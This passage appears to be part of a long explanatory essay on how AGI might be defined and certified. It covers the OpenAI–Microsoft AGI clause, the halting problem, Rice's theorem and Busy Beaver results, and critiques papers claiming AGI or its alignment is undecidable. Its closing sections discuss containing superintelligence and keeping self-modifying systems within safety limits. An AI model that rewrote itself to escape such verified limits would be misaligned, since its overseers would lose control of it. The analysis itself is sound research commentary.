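Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers a stricter criterion, that you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. He judges that AI clearly has not met it. Some people reply that the models are already intelligent enough and only lack the software to act as workers. Todd answers that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the software yet, we don't yet have AGI. Unlike Nilsson's criterion, this one also depends on price, because an employer would not hire a machine that worked as well as a person but cost ten times as much.

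For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a contractual criterion for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how they tried to make this precise. OpenAI's charter described AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, a standard that would be hard for a court to apply. According to a December 2024 press report, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors.

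Profit is poor evidence of general intelligence, even though accountants can estimate it. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A firm might also build an AGI and earn little from it because of competition or legal restrictions. For similar reasons, Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 against definitions that require a system to be in use.

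OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing it. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. At the same time, the companies made less depend on the verdict by letting Microsoft keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the procedure had not changed.

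Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI may now offer all its services through any cloud provider. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The two companies had settled the question commercially and no longer needed anyone to decide whether a system was an AGI.

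### Whether a human list fits a machine

Hendrycks and colleagues start from human psychology because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their list also has some independence because psychologists compiled it for other purposes. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones a favoured system fails. This is an advantage because firms tend to define AGI by whatever their best model does well. But he distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results, which people made with AI in mind.

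A list that comes from factor analysis can also have gaps. The method finds abilities from differences in people's scores, so it cannot group a test on which every adult gets full marks with any others. Knowing that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa may be essential to intelligence, yet an analysis of adult test scores would never reveal it. A machine might lack such abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding questions that nearly everyone can answer, such as the one about the glass bottle, and by asking whether events in a video are physically possible, but nobody knows whether these additions cover every ability that people take for granted.

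Some items on a list of human abilities may be unnecessary for a machine. Burnell and colleagues include forgetting, the ability to clear out information that is wrong or no longer useful. People need it to keep their memories manageable, but a machine with ample storage might do as well by marking old information as out of date. The list must also cover abilities that people lack. A language model takes in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and Burnell and colleagues propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. They call their list a starting point, and expect that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities missing from the list.

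### The theory behind the criteria

All these lists concern outputs, but their writers still need some idea of how intelligence works, most clearly when they test memory. A model that retains nothing between conversations can answer questions about last week's meeting if someone gives it the transcript each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", where a strength (handling a very long text) hides a weakness (not being able to learn from experience). Burnell and colleagues deliberately take no position on how a machine stores information, and ask only how well it keeps track of things over time. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, but they hesitate over a system that looks up historical facts on the internet, because a memory test would then measure its ability to search.

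If two systems answer every question about the meeting equally well, someone who judges only capabilities has no reason to prefer the one that remembers over the one that rereads. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that the answers will not stay equally good. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. A tester can check this by assigning such work. If rereading succeeds there too with a reasonable amount of computation, the objection to it is much weaker.

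One can give the same reply for the list as a whole. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. For example, they expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects. This theory is much more modest than the one Deutsch asks for, because it concerns which abilities a task requires, not how a mind produces them. It can also turn out to be wrong. If a system without one of the faculties did everything that people do, that faculty would not belong on the list. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance in practice.

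## Why it is hard to prove that a program halts or never produces output

Examiners who work from a list of criteria still see only a system's answers to the questions they chose. A proof from the code can cover every input, as it did for sorting programs. A theory like the one Deutsch wants would have to support such proofs about programs that nobody has run. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that any single procedure for proving things about every program has limits. People can still prove things about a particular program, although that can be very hard too.

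### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten stops, and one that counts upwards without a limit runs forever. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. It is undecidable, meaning no single procedure answers it correctly for every program and input.

*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof that the halting problem is undecidable. The proof relies on the fact that a program is text, so one program can take another program, or itself, as input.

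1. Suppose there is a checker, H, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Use H to write a new program, Q. Given any program p, Q first runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own code.
3. If the answer is "halts", Q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Q stops.
4. Now run Q on its own code. If H answers "halts", Q loops forever. If H answers "runs forever", Q stops. H is wrong in both cases, so there is no such checker.

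For each proposed checker, the proof constructs a program that the checker cannot handle, but we may still know what that program does. Suppose H is never wrong but sometimes fails to answer. H cannot answer when Q runs on its own code, because either answer would be wrong. Q therefore waits for H forever, and we know that Q never stops. We could build this case into an improved checker, but the same construction would then produce another program that the new checker cannot handle.

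The word "undecidable" applies to a question about infinitely many programs. For one program, either the procedure "answer yes" or the procedure "answer no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. People who call a question about one program undecidable usually mean that nobody has found a proof of the answer, or that the answer cannot be proved from a certain set of axioms.

### From halting to printing

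The same limit applies to output. For any program M, we can build a second program that runs M with its output switched off and prints "1" if M halts. The second program prints something exactly when M halts. If a procedure could determine, for every program, whether it ever prints anything, we could apply it to the second program and find out whether M halts. No procedure can do that for every M, so no procedure can always determine whether a program will never print anything.

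Conversely, given any program, we can build a second one that runs the first and halts only when the first prints something. A procedure that decides whether a program halts would then also tell us whether the first program ever prints. The two questions are therefore equally hard.

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) does not mention halting, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, although people usually credit the halting theorem to this paper by Turing. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no procedure can always tell whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, such as 0. Stephen Kleene published the now familiar halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

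Turing first asked whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits. Suppose a procedure could always answer this. We could then list all the machines that print infinitely many zeros and ones, and build a new machine that goes down the list. Its first digit is the opposite of the first machine's first digit, its second is the opposite of the second machine's second digit, and so on. The new machine prints infinitely many digits, so it must be on the list. If it is seventh, its seventh digit has to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists.

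He then showed that a procedure for the printing question would also determine whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. With such a procedure, we could check whether a given machine prints at least one 0, at least two, and so on. A second machine could run these checks in order and print a 0 only if it reaches a "no". If the second machine never prints a 0, the first prints infinitely many, and we could use the procedure to find out whether the second ever does. We could do the same for ones, and so learn whether the first machine prints infinitely many digits. We have just seen that no procedure can determine this.

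### Why waiting cannot confirm silence

The question "does this program ever print?" is semi-decidable, because if the answer is yes, running the program for long enough will confirm it. But if nothing has appeared after a million steps, the program might still print on the next one. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker describes the same asymmetry for halting: brute force can in principle confirm that a program halts, but it can be hard to prove that even one program runs forever.

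A cleverer method cannot confirm the silence of every silent program either. If one could, we could alternate between running one step of the method and one step of the program. Eventually, either the program would print something or the method would confirm that it never will. We could then determine for every program whether it ever prints, which is impossible.

A program that has stopped producing output may still be making progress. If a program returns to the same memory contents and the same next instruction, it will repeat forever, and an observer can detect this. Hamkins and Nenu explain that the hard cases are programs that neither stop nor repeat. They describe one that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and prints a digit for each pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many pairs. If there are only finitely many,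 the program will eventually print its last digit but keep searching larger numbers forever.

It is harder still to tell whether a program halts on every input. A sorting program has to do this to be correct, because it fails if it hangs on even one list. Two constructions show that no procedure can always confirm either answer:

- Program A ignores its input and runs M. It halts on every input exactly when M halts. A procedure that always confirmed a true "no" would therefore confirm that M runs forever whenever it does.
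- Program B takes a number n and runs M for n steps. If M has stopped by then, B loops forever, and otherwise B stops. B halts on every input exactly when M never halts, so a procedure that always confirmed a true "yes" would also confirm that M runs forever.

| Question about a program | Can a procedure always confirm a true "yes"? | Can a procedure always confirm a true "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it ever print? | Yes, by running it | No |
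| Does it never print? | No | Yes, by running it |
| Does it halt on every input? | No | No |

A procedure that decided whether a program ever prints would also decide whether it never prints, since the answers are opposites. But it would not be enough to decide whether a program halts on every input. Even if we could find out whether the program halts on any particular input, we would have to check the inputs one by one. We would eventually find an input on which it hangs if there is one, but otherwise we would go on checking forever. Turing's question of whether a program prints infinitely many digits is equally hard. Hamkins and Nenu note that his first result, that no procedure can answer this question, is therefore weaker than the halting theorem, because it is less surprising that no procedure can solve a harder problem.

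### Rice's theorem

Undecidability extends beyond halting and printing. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that every behavioural property that some programs have and others lack is undecidable over all programs (Rice's theorem).

No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Given any program M, we can build a program T that takes a list, runs M with its output switched off, then sorts the list by merging and returns the result. If M halts, T sorts every list correctly, though perhaps slowly. If M runs forever, T never returns anything. A procedure that could always determine whether T sorts correctly could therefore always determine whether M halts, which is impossible.

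The general proof follows the same steps. Choose any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack, and suppose that a program that never gives any output lacks it. (If such a program has the property, use the opposite property, since a procedure that decides one decides the other.) Some program G has the property. Build a new program that first runs M silently and then does whatever G does with its input. If M halts, the new program gives the same outputs as G and so has the property. If M runs forever, the new program gives no output and so lacks it. A procedure that decides the property would therefore also decide whether M halts.

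The proof relies on the property being behavioural when it concludes that the new program has the property because G has it. The two programs have different code, and one is slower, but they give the same outputs. The argument does not work for properties such as having fewer than 1,000 lines of code, which we can check by counting, or stopping within five steps, which we can check by running the program for five steps.

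The phrase "over all programs" matters because the procedure has to give the right answer about the program built from M and G. A procedure limited to programs written in a restricted style might never be given such a program. Teaching notes from the University of Illinois describe the theorem as covering "any non-trivial question about other programs", which is too broad because the theorem covers only questions about programs' behaviour.

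Some properties covered by the theorem are still semi-decidable. For example, if a program gives an answer for at least one input, we can confirm this by running it for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on until it answers.

### Programs that encode open problems

A very short program can be as hard to analyse as a famous mathematical problem. The modern form of Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. A program can take each even number above 2 in turn, try all pairs of smaller primes, and stop if no pair adds up to the number. This program halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Any programming student could write it and understand each step, but nobody knows whether it halts, because nobody has proved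 the conjecture or found a counterexample.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Turing machine with only 25 states can carry out this search. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Each state determines, for each symbol the machine might read, what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, has confirmed that the construction is correct.

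Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts only if it finds one. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent set of axioms of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove from the axioms of ZF that it does. Stronger axioms may be enough to prove it, but we would then have to trust those axioms. The halting theorem by itself does not establish this limit on proofs about a particular program.

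Smaller machines may have the same property. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 432 states whose construction still needed verification. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin about research on small programs, reports that someone who used GPT-6 Astra in the search claimed to have found one with 256 states. A formal check was still in progress.

### The five-state Busy Beaver

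In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long a two-symbol machine with n states can run before it halts, if it starts on a tape of zeros. The answer is S(n), often called a Busy Beaver number. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

If we know S(n), the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take on a blank tape before halting, we can confirm that an n-state machine will never halt by running it past that number. For example, S(4) is 107, so a four-state machine that has not stopped after 107 steps never will. A program that could compute S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape. No such program exists, because a machine can begin by writing any input onto the tape, which makes this version of the problem as undecidable as the general one. People can still work out individual values of S(n).

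In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brubaker describes how Pascal Michel later showed that it carries out a simple calculation. The machine starts with x = 0 and divides x by 3. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3, and if the remainder is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, it halts. The sequence begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114. The fifteenth number, 12,284, is the first to leave a remainder of 2.

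Nobody could yet rule out that another five-state machine ran for longer before halting. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870. In 2024 a group of online volunteers, most of them without an academic affiliation, proved it using the proof assistant Coq.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. The proof avoids checking most of them by starting with a machine that has no instructions and adding one only when the machine reaches a step that has none. This leaves 181,385,789 machines. For each of them, the proof has to show either that the machine halts within the limit or that it never halts.

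The volunteers usually proved that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that includes the starting position and contains no situation in which the machine halts. The set also had to be closed, meaning that every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set. Suppose a machine starts by reading a 0 in state A, writes a 0, moves right and stays in state A. It will always find another 0 there, so the set of situations in which it reads a 0 in state A is enough to prove that it runs forever. The volunteers wrote programs that found such proofs for large families of machines.

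Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by running the machine one step at a time. According to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude that month to translate most of the five-state proof into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July.

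People have even settled a harder question for very small machines. Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* describes a version of the Busy Beaver problem in which a machine beeps whenever it enters a certain state. The question is how late the last beep can come among machines that eventually stop beeping. No program could compute the answer for every number of states, even if given all the ordinary Busy Beaver numbers. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, researchers had proved by August 2026 that the answer for four states is 32,779,478.

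### The six-state machines that remain open

The same method of listing machines gives about 33 billion with six states. In May 2023, researchers did not know whether 1,458,704 of them halt. By 30 October 2026, they had reduced that number to 608. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that this count leaves out machines whose outcome is known to follow from that of another machine on the list. Including them gives 1,303. The proof assistant has checked only part of this work, so the list is less certain than the five-state result. Volunteers increasingly use AI to solve the remaining cases, and the September bulletin credits AI with much of that month's progress.

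Antihydra is the best known of the open machines. In Brubaker's account, it starts with x = 8. If x is even, it replaces x with 3x/2, and if x is odd, with (3x − 1)/2. It counts the even and odd numbers it has replaced, and halts if the odd count is ever more than twice the even count. The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202. After these eight replacements, the even count is six and the odd count is two.

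If even and odd numbers turn up about as unpredictably as heads and tails, the two counts should stay nearly equal. Researchers have simulated Antihydra for more than 270 billion steps, and the counts have stayed nearly equal so far. An estimate on BusyBeaverWiki puts the chance that it will ever halt below one in 10 to the power of 28 billion. The estimate is very strong evidence that Antihydra runs forever, but it is not a proof, because it treats a completely determined sequence as random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad model of this kind can give a 100% chance of halting for a machine that provably never halts.

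Even machines that do halt can run for too long for anyone to see them finish. The longest-running six-state machine that researchers have proved to halt takes more steps than a power tower of 11 million tens, where a tower of three tens is 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. Although waiting can in principle confirm that a machine halts, researchers had to prove that this one does by reasoning about its rules.

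Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they know others have made similar predictions before. In 1963 Radó called the situation for four states "entirely hopeless", but Brady published the answer twenty years later.

### Proofs about particular programs

Programmers don't need a procedure that handles every program, because they often have just one program to check and know why it should work. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others is a simple example. It repeatedly replaces the pair with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by the second, until the second number is 0. Starting with 48 and 18, this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The second number gets smaller every time and can't fall below zero, so the method must stop for every pair of positive whole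 numbers.

Termination provers are programs that automatically search for arguments of this kind, usually by looking for a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever. They are consistent with the halting theorem because they can stop without reaching a verdict. According to the University of Illinois notes, existing programs can tell whether most of the programs we give them halt, but each must sometimes answer "I can't tell". The notes give no figures, and the proportion would depend on the programs tested.

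Programmers can also write in a language that makes endless loops impossible. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (Karper, 2013) describes a small language called FOR, in which the number of repetitions of each loop is set before the loop starts, so every program halts. FOR programs can still add, multiply and test whether a number is prime.

FOR programs always halt, but no FOR program can run every other FOR program. If one could, we could use it to write a FOR program that takes any FOR program, runs it on its own code, and returns "true" if the result is "false", and "false" otherwise. Given its own code, this program would have to halt and return "true" exactly when it returns "false", which is a contradiction. So a language that guarantees halting must leave out some useful programs.

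We can know that a program always halts and still be unable to answer many questions about its outputs. For example, we can write a FOR program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes. The program halts on every input, but to prove that it never reports a failure, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture. Neural networks raise a similar difficulty. A network may do a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, even though nobody can say what it would produce for every possible prompt.

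### Computers with finite memory

The halting theorem assumes that programs can use as much memory as they need, which no real computer can provide. A machine with three bits of memory can be in only 2³ = 8 states, if we count everything that affects its next step as memory. If it receives no further input and has not halted after eight steps, it must have been in some state twice. Since each state determines the next, it will repeat the same steps forever.

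We can therefore decide in principle whether any machine with a known, finite amount of memory halts, and whether it ever prints, by watching it until it halts or repeats a condition. If the machine takes inputs as it runs, we can follow every possible input from each condition, and there are still only finitely many conditions. The halting proof does not apply to these machines because a checker that works this way needs more memory than the machines it checks. Program Q contains the checker, so Q is too large to be one of those machines.

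Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible conditions. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 37 letters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conditions. A computer running at a billion steps per second would need more than 6 × 10⁷³ years to go through them all. No known general method avoids this kind of growth.

We can prove that some programs halt without running them to the end. Suppose a program uses 300 bits as a counter, starts at zero, adds one at every step, and stops when all the bits are ones. We cannot wait for it to finish, but we know that it will, because the number of steps left goes down by one each time.

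## Whether general intelligence is undecidable

If general intelligence is a behavioural property, then by Rice's theorem nobody can write a checker that always tells which programs have it. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, by which they mean intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted people. They infer that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

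### What follows from Rice's theorem

Alfonseca and colleagues state Rice's theorem for any property that some programs have and others lack, and give "display superintelligence" as an example. Rice proved it only for properties that depend on a program's outputs alone, so their conclusion follows only if superintelligence is such a property.

Even with that premise, it would not follow that people could never recognise a superintelligent machine. Some undecidable properties can still be confirmed when they hold. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof that a proof checker accepts, some programs print such a proof and others don't, so printing one is an undecidable property. But it is semi-decidable, because anyone who runs a program that prints a proof will eventually see it. Similarly, we might be unable to predict that a machine would be superintelligent and still find out once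 it had done something that only a superintelligence could do.

The inference would also apply to people. If some program can do whatever a brain does, as Deutsch argues, then no procedure could pick out all the programs that think like people. We still recognise one another's intelligence, because we only have to judge the people we meet.

### Whether speed is part of intelligence

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, questions the premise that intelligence depends only on outputs. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Its answers might be impressive, but the delay would probably affect how intelligent we thought it was. He therefore conjectures that an intelligent program must answer within some time limit, which may be longer for longer inputs.

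If he is right, intelligence is not a behavioural property. Adding a long enough loop that does nothing would push any intelligent program past the time limit, so it would no longer count as intelligent even though its outputs were the same. Rice's theorem covers only properties that programs with the same outputs must share, so it would not apply to intelligence.

Fox says it remains open whether intelligence is decidable, because a property can fall outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. One example is the property of sorting correctly and having an even number of lines. Adding a blank line to a program with this property disqualifies it without changing its outputs, so the property is not behavioural. But if a procedure could always recognise these programs, we could use it to test whether any program sorts correctly, first adding a blank line if the program had an odd number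 of lines. Rice's theorem rules out such a test.

Fox also offers a way to prove that some properties of this kind are undecidable. He groups all programs into families whose members give identical outputs. A property is undecidable if it belongs to every member of at least one family, and to only finitely many programs outside the families it covers completely. He suggests that someone might use this result to settle whether intelligence is undecidable, but it can't apply if his conjecture is true, because every family contains programs too slow to count as intelligent.

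A theory of the kind Deutsch hopes for might also fall outside the scope of Rice's theorem, because it would distinguish a program that derives an explanation from one that has stored it, even if their outputs are the same.

### Majumdar's definition of AGI

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Angshul Majumdar defines AGI formally and tries to prove that nobody can certify it. On his definition, a program is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a task distribution, a scoring method and a resource budget. The budget limits computation, memory, practice attempts, time and the use of outside tools.

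The program must meet nine conditions. For breadth, it must reach a required score on, say, at least 90% of the tasks from the distribution. It must also adapt to a new task with limited practice and do better on new tasks because of earlier ones. If it can do two tasks separately, it should usually be able to do them in combination. Small changes to a task should not ruin the program's performance. The remaining conditions concern pursuing goals, benefiting from tools, judging its own chances of success and respecting constraints such as safety rules.

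Majumdar concludes that it is a category error to predict when AGI will arrive without saying which tasks and conditions the prediction covers. Asking for that precision is reasonable, although people can often make useful predictions about loosely defined things.

### How much a change of tasks matters

Majumdar's fragility result concerns how changes in the task distribution affect breadth. Suppose a program succeeds at 95% of tasks and the bar is 90%. If 6% of the probability moves to tasks that the program fails, taken proportionally from all the others, its success rate falls to 0.94 × 95% = 89.3%. The program no longer qualifies, although it is unchanged.

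The proof works only if the share of probability that moves is larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 10% in this example. *The Relativity of AGI* is therefore wrong to describe such changes as "arbitrarily small". The share needed to disqualify a program depends on how far the program is above the bar. When probability is moved in this proportional way, the share is about 5.3% for a program at 95% success and about 9.1% for one at 99%. However the change is made, moving a given share of the probability can't lower the success rate by more than that share. A program at 95% will therefore survive every change of less than 5%, and an arbitrarily small change can disqualify only a program that is exactly at the bar.

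A related theorem in the paper has a similar fault. Majumdar argues that a program is not robust if some permitted change to the tasks harms its performance on even a tiny share of them. But his definition of robustness tolerates some share of failures. If it tolerates 5%, a change that harms performance on 1% of tasks is acceptable. The proof is valid only if the definition tolerates no failures.

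The fragility result also applies to people. A good family doctor who had to spend much of the week on brain surgery would soon fall below any reasonable standard, but we would not conclude that she had never been competent. The result is a good reason to state which tasks a claim of AGI covers, and to look for the kinds of task a system fails at before relying on it for different work.

### Whether a resource budget changes the answer

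Majumdar's main theorem is that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is an AGI, even when the tasks, distribution, scoring and budget are fixed. He argues that Rice's theorem applies because his definition depends only on how a program behaves within its budget, and because some programs meet the definition and others don't.

The proof of Rice's theorem does not directly apply here, because he considers only programs that keep within their budgets. The proof relies on a program that first runs another program and may wait for it forever. A program that waits forever exceeds any time limit, so the procedure does not have to classify it. Whether the theorem still holds depends on the kind of budget and on what the definition requires.

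Suppose every task is given as text and has the same budget, say a million steps. The program can then read at most a million characters before it has to answer. There are only finitely many texts of that length, so a checker could in principle try them all and record everything the program will ever do. There are also only finitely many possible records, so a finite list could give the correct verdict for each. The list would be far too long to use, and perhaps nobody would know how to write it, but a question is decidable as long as a correct procedure exists. The theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* is therefore false for such a budget.

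If the budget increases with the size of the task, undecidability can return, even for very easy tasks. Suppose task n is to say whether n is even. A program first checks whether every even number from 4 to n is the sum of two primes. If so, it answers correctly, and otherwise it answers wrongly. The program finishes on every task because it checks only finitely many numbers. But it solves every task only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody knows whether it is.

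We can replace the search for a counterexample with any program M. On task n, the new program runs M for n steps, then answers correctly if M has not halted and wrongly if it has. The new program always finishes, and it solves every task exactly when M never halts. A procedure that could always tell whether such programs solve every task would therefore solve the halting problem. These programs can all meet a suitable time limit, so the argument also bears on Fox's open question. Requiring an intelligent program to be fast does not make intelligence decidable if the program must also succeed at infinitely many tasks.

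### Success rates instead of perfect success

Most definitions of AGI do not require perfect success. Suppose the tasks come from a computable distribution, meaning that a program can calculate each task's probability. For example, task 1 might have probability 1/2, task 2 probability 1/4, task 3 probability 1/8, and so on. The first 20 tasks together then have all but about one-millionth of the probability. If we run a program on these 20 tasks and mark its answers, we know its overall success rate to within one-millionth. The program based on Goldbach's conjecture passes all 20, so its success rate is above 99.9999%, even though nobody knows whether it solves every task.

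The same method works for any computable distribution if the program always finishes and we can mark its answers. We run tasks and add up their probabilities until the total probability of the tasks not yet run is as small as we like. If the pass mark is 90%, this eventually shows whether a program passes, unless its success rate is exactly 90%.

The exact case is still undecidable. Suppose the Goldbach program is modified to fail task 1 and the bar is set at 50%. If the conjecture is true, the program's success rate is exactly 50%, so it qualifies. Otherwise it falls short by less than one part in 10³⁰, because every even number from 4 to 100 satisfies the conjecture. Replacing the Goldbach search with an arbitrary program M shows that no procedure can always decide whether a program reaches exactly 50%.

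So if budgets can grow, Majumdar's theorem may hold for a definition with a sharp threshold, but an examiner could avoid the problem by accepting every program with a success rate above 90%, rejecting every program below 89%, and allowing either verdict in between. A procedure can always do this, because it only has to estimate the success rate to within less than half a percentage point.

| What the definition requires | Can one procedure always decide? |
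|---|---|
| Any behavioural property, with one fixed budget for all tasks given as text | Yes, in principle |
| Success on every one of infinitely many tasks, with a growing budget | No |
| A success rate of at least 90% under a computable distribution | Not if the rate may be exactly 90% |
| The same, with either verdict allowed from 89% to 90% | Yes |

The last two rows assume a growing budget too, and programs that always finish. Most of Majumdar's other conditions concern averages or probabilities, which an examiner can estimate. But robustness has to hold for every permitted change to the tasks. If there are infinitely many such changes, trying them one at a time may reveal a failure but can never show that there is none.

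Nobody knows the exact distribution of the work people do, so examiners would have to draw tasks at random from a large collection. About 2,050 tasks are enough to estimate any success rate to within three percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of a larger error. Such a test gives strong evidence but not certainty. If each task took a day, running them one after another would take more than five years.

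*The Relativity of AGI* contains a theorem that seems to rule out even this kind of evidence. According to the theorem, no fixed number of observed tasks lets an examiner judge a program reliably under every possible distribution. The proof compares a distribution on which the program does well with one that also includes a fixed share of tasks it fails. But an examiner who draws more tasks is more likely to see the program fail one. If the program fails 20% of tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in 30 draws is only about 0.1%. The claim is more plausible for programs very close to the bar, since telling a success rate of 89.99% from one of 90.01% would take tens of millions of tasks.

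### Arbitrary programs and chosen programs

Undecidability matters most to someone who has to judge whatever program they are given. The usual reply is that engineers can instead choose which program to build. They may avoid programs they cannot analyse, just as programmers who want to be sure that a loop ends can write one that counts down.

Fox quotes a version of this reply that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 2019 about controlling intelligent machines. Russell said that if engineers had to take an arbitrary, highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it, "we would be toast", but that fortunately they can decide what goes into the machine from the beginning.

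The same reply applies to certifying intelligence. Majumdar shows at most that no procedure gives the right verdict on every program. A procedure that answers "I can't tell" when it has no proof, as termination provers do, would never wrongly certify a program. It would miss some programs that qualify, but an engineer who wanted a certificate could write a program that the procedure accepted. Majumdar also concludes that an AGI cannot certify itself, but his argument is only that no AGI can contain a procedure that is right about every program, including itself. This would not prevent an AGI from finding a correct proof about its own code.

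But the reply helps only if engineers choose programs they can analyse. Fox points out that many of today's most advanced systems are black boxes even to the people who build them, and worries that future ones may be so hard to understand that they might as well have come from outer space. Since training rather than an engineer sets the numbers in a neural network, an examiner who receives one is closer to the position Russell wanted to avoid.

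### Whether generality removes the choice

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that engineers cannot avoid undecidability by choosing a suitable program, because any program they could verify would not be general. He writes about alignment, which here means whether a system stays within the safety limits people set, but most of his reasoning applies to any behavioural property, including general intelligence.

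The argument's first main premise is that an AGI must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a general-purpose computer can. The second is that it must be able to rewrite its own program without any fixed limit on the changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker could in principle search through every case for one fixed, finite system, although this may take impractically long. He denies that any procedure can tell in advance whether a self-modifying system will keep a verified property.

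To prove this, he considers a rule that turns each program into its next version. He assumes that the next version's outputs depend only on the current version's outputs, not on its code. Whether the rule changes a program's status (from safe to unsafe or the reverse) is then a behavioural property. If the rule changes the status of some programs but not others, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its status will change.

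This proof does not establish the stronger claim about an already verified system. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, the property is giving an answer to every input, and under the rewriting rule the next version can answer only the input 0. Whether an arbitrary program will change its status is undecidable, but only because we may not know whether it has the property now. Once we have verified that it does, we know the next version will lose it.

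The stronger claim is true for some other rewriting rules. Suppose the property is answering question 1, and the next version will answer question 1 the way the current version answers question 2. Knowing that the current version answers question 1 does not tell us whether it answers question 2, and no procedure can determine this for every program. But this is again a result about all programs, and an engineer can choose one that provably answers every question. Every later version will then do so too.

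Turing-completeness does not prevent such proofs either. A program could run any other program a user gives it and delete every digit from the output. It could carry out any computation and report the result in letters, yet we can easily prove that it never prints a 7. Rice's theorem does not stop us from proving things about one particular program like this, even though the programs it runs may be impossible to predict.

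The argument therefore depends mainly on unrestricted self-modification. An engineer could build a system that adopts a new version of itself only after a fixed proof checker accepts a proof that the new version keeps both the property and the checking procedure. If the first version has the property and the checker is sound, every later version will have it too. The theorem doesn't cover this system, because it assumes that rewriting makes at least one program lose the property. The system would have to keep its proof checker unchanged, or rely on stronger axioms to justify replacing it, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

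Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar restrictions and accepts that his theorem may not apply if a system can make only a small, fixed set of changes. He regards this as giving up some capacity for self-improvement, and a system that must prove its actions safe would also have to forgo safe actions whose proofs were too long. These are real drawbacks, but he goes further and treats a system that has stopped changing its behaviour in this way as narrow, whatever it can do.

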